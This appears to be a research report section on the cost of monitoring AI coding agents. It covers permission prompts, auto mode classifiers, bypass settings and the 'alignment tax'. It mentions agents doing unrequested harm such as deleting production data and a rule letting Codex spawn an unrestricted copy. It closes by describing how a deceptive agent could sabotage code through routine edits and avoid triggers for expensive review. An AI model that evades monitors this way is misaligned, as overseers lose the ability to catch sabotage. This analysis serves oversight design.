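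The next table spreads the proposed budget over different numbers of checks. For comparison, the tokens for one auto-mode-style check cost about 0.8 cents.

| Total checks | $10 million budget, per check | $100 million budget, per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 | $100 |
| 100 million | 10 cents | $1 |
| 1 billion | 1 cent | 10 cents |
| 100 billion | 0.01 cents | 0.1 cents |

The cost of running a monitor that took $10 million to build reaches $10 million after about 1.3 billion checks, or 32 million sessions with 40 checks each. GitHub Copilot's users in the United States ran 13.5 million agent sessions in one week. A product of that size could reach 32 million sessions in under three weeks. For a $100 million monitor, running costs could match the build cost in about six months. Both would take longer if sessions were shorter and had fewer checks.

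A company that runs 1,000 sessions a week would need about 600 years. If it tried to recover $10 million in the first year, each $7 session would cost an extra $192.

Small operators therefore have good reason to use a monitor that someone else has built. The Nuro engineer had started building his own, which sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed sensitive actions to a person on Slack. He shelved it when Anthropic released auto mode.

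Another option is to write fixed rules. *TACT-Bench* includes a guard that makes no model calls and had no false blocks in 232 checks, although someone had to turn the company's policy into rules by hand. Writing rules by hand is more practical for an agent with a narrow job than for one that can run any command.

Testing is a recurring cost because agents and attacks keep changing. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. At $60 an hour, that work would cost $7,200, nearly as much as the tokens for a million checks. This is trivial for a large provider, but a company with 1,000 sessions a week would take about six months to make a million checks.

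## Who pays for monitoring and which safeguards stay on

A safeguard may go out of use because the customer does not want to pay for it, the user does not want to be interrupted, or the company that offers it fears losing business to a rival that does not have it. Most of the public evidence concerns interruptions, and most of it comes from the makers of Claude Code and Codex.

### What users do with permission prompts

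Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code normally asked the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and checks.

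A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do push back in other situations. But the option for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning", and users choose it when they want changes, so the 39% includes a lot of ordinary requests for changes.

The hand-written rules are more worrying. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% have one allowing a script interpreter such as Python, which can itself run any shell command. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits nearly anything. If they are shares of only the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of active users have such a rule.

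Anthropic's figure for bypass mode is harder to interpret because it doesn't separate sessions on people's own computers from sessions in containers or on disposable machines, where an agent can do little damage. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for such isolated environments, and some of the sessions presumably ran in them.

OpenAI gives a similar account without the percentages. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated Codex users switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox and the approvals, write very broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. They found a rule in one settings file at OpenAI that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions. Full Access removes only the outside controls, and the model is still trained to avoid breaking the rules.

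Some of Anthropic's customers describe the same pressure. Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypass mode. One engineer told Vorwerck he had wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk. He still checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical. Still, his habit suggests that people will accept interruptions when the stakes are obvious.

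### The study of 1,053 testers

If people approve nearly everything, the prompts may protect them very little. The most direct evidence is the study Anthropic commissioned from a research vendor, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. The vendor changed only the text of one permission prompt per session, so nothing dangerous ran.

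Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%. In this test, having a person review every command alongside the classifier would have added almost no protection.

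The gap is far too large to be chance, but the study favors auto mode in some ways. Anthropic sells the product, paid for the study and published the results. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to classify than the ambiguous cases that cause most mistakes. Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test, and far more in Ji and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous tasks. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the testers' sessions.

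Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

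This comparison uses real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different tasks. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share falls even if auto mode is no safer.

How much auto mode helps depends on what it replaces. In the original engineering post, Anthropic called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, and arguably a step backward for those who had been carefully reviewing every action. The study suggests that few people were reviewing that carefully.

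### How auto mode became free and then the default

When auto mode launched in March 2026, users had to turn it on, and its classifier used their tokens. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that auto mode might slightly affect token use, cost and delay. Within six months, auto mode was on by default, usually at no extra charge.

| Date in 2026 | How users got auto mode | Who paid for the classifier |
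|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Opt-in, on the Team plan | The user |
| Early June | Opt-in, now also on three large cloud platforms | The user |
| 7 August | Still opt-in | Anthropic on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, the customer elsewhere |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team | No change |
| 19 September | Still opt-in for most other customers | Anthropic, wherever its server does the check |
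| 28 September | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider | No change |

Until 7 August, the classifier's calls counted toward subscribers' usage limits, according to a weekly digest from Anthropic (2026), so subscribers had less of their plan left for other work. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms first got auto mode in June, as Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) records. They had to set a special variable to enable it until July, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026).

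Anthropic (2026) states in the Claude Code changelog that, since the September change, Enterprise, API and cloud customers use a server-side classifier by default and aren't charged for its overhead. If the server doesn't review a session, Claude Code makes its own classifier calls, which still count toward the customer's token usage. This can happen if a company routes its traffic through a gateway that strips out the review request, or if the server-side check isn't available yet on the customer's platform or in their region.

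Since 23 September, the panels for the programming tools VS Code and JetBrains have asked users whether to continue or stop when auto mode falls back to paid checks. Users rarely face the price of a safeguard so directly. Anthropic hasn't published how people answer.

Anthropic also expanded the checks that day. Where the server reviews actions, it now also reviews read-only and sandboxed shell commands before they run. If customers paid for each check, each expansion would raise their bills, so a provider that absorbs the cost can widen coverage more freely.

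In November, Anthropic removed the fallback for some sessions, including many that run behind a company gateway. If the server can't check an action in one of these sessions, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the action, unless someone has chosen to keep the old classifier. The change spares customers an unexpected charge but may interrupt them more often.

The new default may do least for the people who most need it, because it applies only if nobody has chosen another mode. Users who have set bypass mode as their personal default keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once about switching. Those who start each session with the bypass option override the new default every time. Anthropic hasn't said whether the share of sessions in bypass mode has fallen from 25% since August.

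Users who had written broad rules but kept the old default are easier to bring under monitoring, because auto mode ignores those rules and checks Python commands that would previously have run without review.

The default also doesn't apply to unattended runs started from a script, which begin in Manual mode. In that mode, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows it. Whoever writes the script has to list the permitted actions, choose auto mode or turn the checks off.

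### Why a provider might absorb the cost

Anthropic has not explained why it dropped the fee for subscribers a week before making auto mode their default. It probably did so because users would resent paying for a check they hadn't chosen. Tech2 wrote that free checks were probably necessary to get people to use the feature.

The cost is also small. An auto-mode-style monitor adds about 4% to the agent's bill at list prices, by the earlier estimate for a 100-action session, and a provider presumably pays less than that for the computing.

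Free checks could also pay for themselves by increasing use. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. If a provider keeps half the list price of every token as gross margin, giving away checks that would otherwise add 4% to the agent's bill would break even with about 4% more paid usage than it would have with no checks.

Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This doesn't prove that auto mode increased their output, because the heaviest users may have adopted it first.

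Encouraging extra usage is a weaker reason to give subscribers free checks, because they mostly pay a fixed fee however much the agent works. Yet subscribers got free checks first. Anthropic may have wanted to keep those customers or move them to larger plans, or it may have found billing easier to change for subscriptions.

Safety can also help sell the product. Anthropic's August announcement includes the prompt-injection results in which Claude Code did better than Codex. Most of that difference probably comes from the models, but a customer reading the announcement may well credit the check.

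Providers sometimes pass the cost of automated checks on to customers. GitHub (2026) announced that from 1 June, Copilot's code reviews would use customers' Actions minutes, the metered computing time they already have for automated tasks. GitHub had rebuilt the reviewer as an agent that could look at more of the repository. Customers may be more willing to pay for code review, whose results they can see, than for a classifier that approves nearly everything and so gives most users nothing to look at.

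### Does price make customers turn monitors off?

Companies have good reason to look for savings. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months. It now limits each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T have also capped staff use, and *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026) reports that Microsoft has introduced limits too.

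The limits vary widely. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) describes monthly budgets that vary by role for sales, customer success and services staff. A leaked memo from the consulting firm Accenture mentions $29 a month per person for Claude, with anything more coming out of project budgets. Accenture denies setting a firm limit and says the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach (Waterschoot, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, 2026).

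The table shows how many of the 100-action sessions priced earlier would fit into these budgets if the customer pays for the monitor and monitor tokens cost as much as agent tokens.

| Monthly budget | No monitor | Auto-mode-style monitor (4%) | Full transcript at every action, own cache (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, $1,500 | 204 | 196 | 107 |
| Salesforce, highest, $1,000 | 136 | 131 | 72 |
| Salesforce, lowest, $100 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 7.2 |
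| Accenture, $29 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Paying for the cheap monitor would leave an Uber engineer with 8 fewer sessions out of 204, and paying for the expensive one would eliminate nearly half of them. A company under budget pressure would save little by switching off a check like auto mode's, but would have a strong reason to avoid a monitor that re-reads the whole transcript before every action.

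Clear public cases of a company disabling a monitor to save tokens are hard to find. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, describes caps on staff use of AI and reports experts' advice to choose tasks more carefully and use cheaper models. These measures reduce spending on the agent itself, which is most of the total.

The nearest thing to direct evidence is two forum posts. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer surprised by the number of reviews asked whether they counted against paid usage and how to disable them. Another user suggested going back to manual approval or loosening the policies. Manual approval would bring back the prompts that lead people to switch to Full Access, and looser policies would let more actions through unreviewed. The customer didn't say what they decided.

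In *Code Review Usage Limit Issue*, a Codex user describes using up the separate quota for code reviews within a couple of hours, with more than 90% of the agent allowance left. The user wanted to keep reviews on, but they were unavailable for about a week, during which the agent could keep writing code. A provider that wants people to keep checking an agent's work could let the review allowance grow with the agent's usage.

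Settings that switch off monitoring are easy to find. In Claude Code, administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organization, and users can choose bypass mode. According to OpenAI, setting the approval policy in Codex to "never" leaves Auto-review with nothing to review. But a setting doesn't record whether someone changed it because of cost, delay, false alarms or a company rule.

Anthropic's usage data could help separate price from the other reasons people didn't use auto mode. Between 7 and 14 August, auto mode was free for subscribers but not yet the default. If its use rose sharply that week, some people had probably been avoiding it because of the price. The announcement may also have attracted users, so the result would be only a rough guide. API and Enterprise customers had a similar period between 19 and 28 September.

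Budget cuts can also weaken a safeguard indirectly. Auto mode doesn't support older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so when a company keeps its staff on one of them to save money, they have to rely on manual prompts instead. Companies can avoid this by using Haiku 5.5, which is newer and cheaper and supports auto mode.

Friction is therefore much better documented than price as a reason people weaken safeguards. This may be partly because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell products that reduce interruptions, which gives them an incentive to measure the harm interruptions do. Neither has published comparable figures on how customers respond to the cost of a check.

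### Would competition drive out expensive safeguards?

People who work on AI safety call the extra cost of making a system safe an "alignment tax". A common argument is that a company can't sustain a large alignment tax, because customers will switch to a rival whose agents cost half as much or take half as long.

The argument is weak when the monitor is cheap. A company that dropped an auto-mode-style check would save about 4% of the agent's cost, while moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 roughly halves the cost of the 100-action session. Customers would barely notice 4% next to price changes of that size, and many prefer the check to the prompts it replaces.

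Auto mode is therefore a poor test of the competitive argument, because it makes the product more convenient as well as safer. A safeguard that doubled costs or delayed every action would be a better test. OpenAI appears to take competitive pressure seriously even for a tool that developers like. It says practical considerations led it to choose "high-signal settings with minimal alignment tax" for its automated code reviewer.

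One reply to the competitive argument is that a company doesn't have to pay the tax on everything. Most actions can't cause a catastrophe, so it could reserve very expensive safeguards for the few that can. The added cost is:

added cost = share of actions selected × (cost multiple − 1)

Spending 100 times the normal amount on 0.1% of actions adds 0.001 × 99, or about 10%, to total spending. In the 100-action session, the average action costs just over 7 cents, so 100 times that is about $7.35. That would pay for seven full readings of the transcript at the agent's prices, or about seven minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour.

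The 10% figure is correct only if the dangerous actions cost as much as the average action. They will cost more if they come late in a session, when each call carries a longer history. The last action in the example costs 1.6 times the average, so if every selected action cost that much, the added cost would be about 16%.

Finding the right 0.1% of actions is a bigger problem. Auto mode's error rates give an idea of how hard this is, although Anthropic designed it to block actions, not to pick out catastrophic risks. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which one action in 1,000 is dangerous and every action the selector flags gets the 100-fold treatment.

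| Selector | Share of actions selected | Dangerous actions missed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.1% | 0% | 10% |
| Both stages of auto mode | 0.48% | 17% | 48% |
| First stage of auto mode alone | 8.6% | 6.6% | 850% |

*The costs leave out the selector itself.*

With both stages, more than four fifths of the money would go to checking harmless actions. Keeping the added cost under 20% while catching every dangerous action would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a quarter of auto mode's rate.

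If the selector misses 17% of the dangerous actions, those actions get no extra scrutiny, and spending more on a better safeguard won't change that. Lowering the selector's threshold catches more of them but quickly becomes unaffordable, as the last row of the table shows.

A company could choose a smaller multiple. Spending ten times the normal cost on the actions that both stages flag would add only about 4%. In the example session, that would provide 73 cents for each flagged action, enough for a reviewer priced at a fifth of the agent's rates to read the finished transcript three times.

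Fixed boundaries can identify risky actions without using any tokens. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex's sandbox passed 7.2% of actions to the reviewer, 72 times the share assumed in the reply. At that rate, a company willing to add 10% to its costs could spend only about 1.4 times the cost of an average action on each review, or about 10 cents in the example session.

A company could redesign the work so that fewer actions need expensive monitoring. Many businesses already give only a few employees direct access to the bank account and have everyone else send them requests. Similarly, ordinary agents could work without production passwords or payment access and hand any step that needs them to a specially vetted, heavily monitored agent. The company would then know which actions need the expensive monitoring, because only that agent could take them. It would still have to check the requests,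 since an ordinary agent could make a harmful request look harmless.

This works best for harm done in a single identifiable step, such as a payment, a deletion or a software release, and less well for harm built up from ordinary steps. An agent that wanted to sabotage a program could add a subtle flaw through several routine edits, none of which would cross a boundary or look like one of the most dangerous actions. A deceptive agent would also have a reason to avoid whatever triggers the expensive review. To catch such agents, a company would need a monitor cheap enough to run on nearly everything, including routine work.
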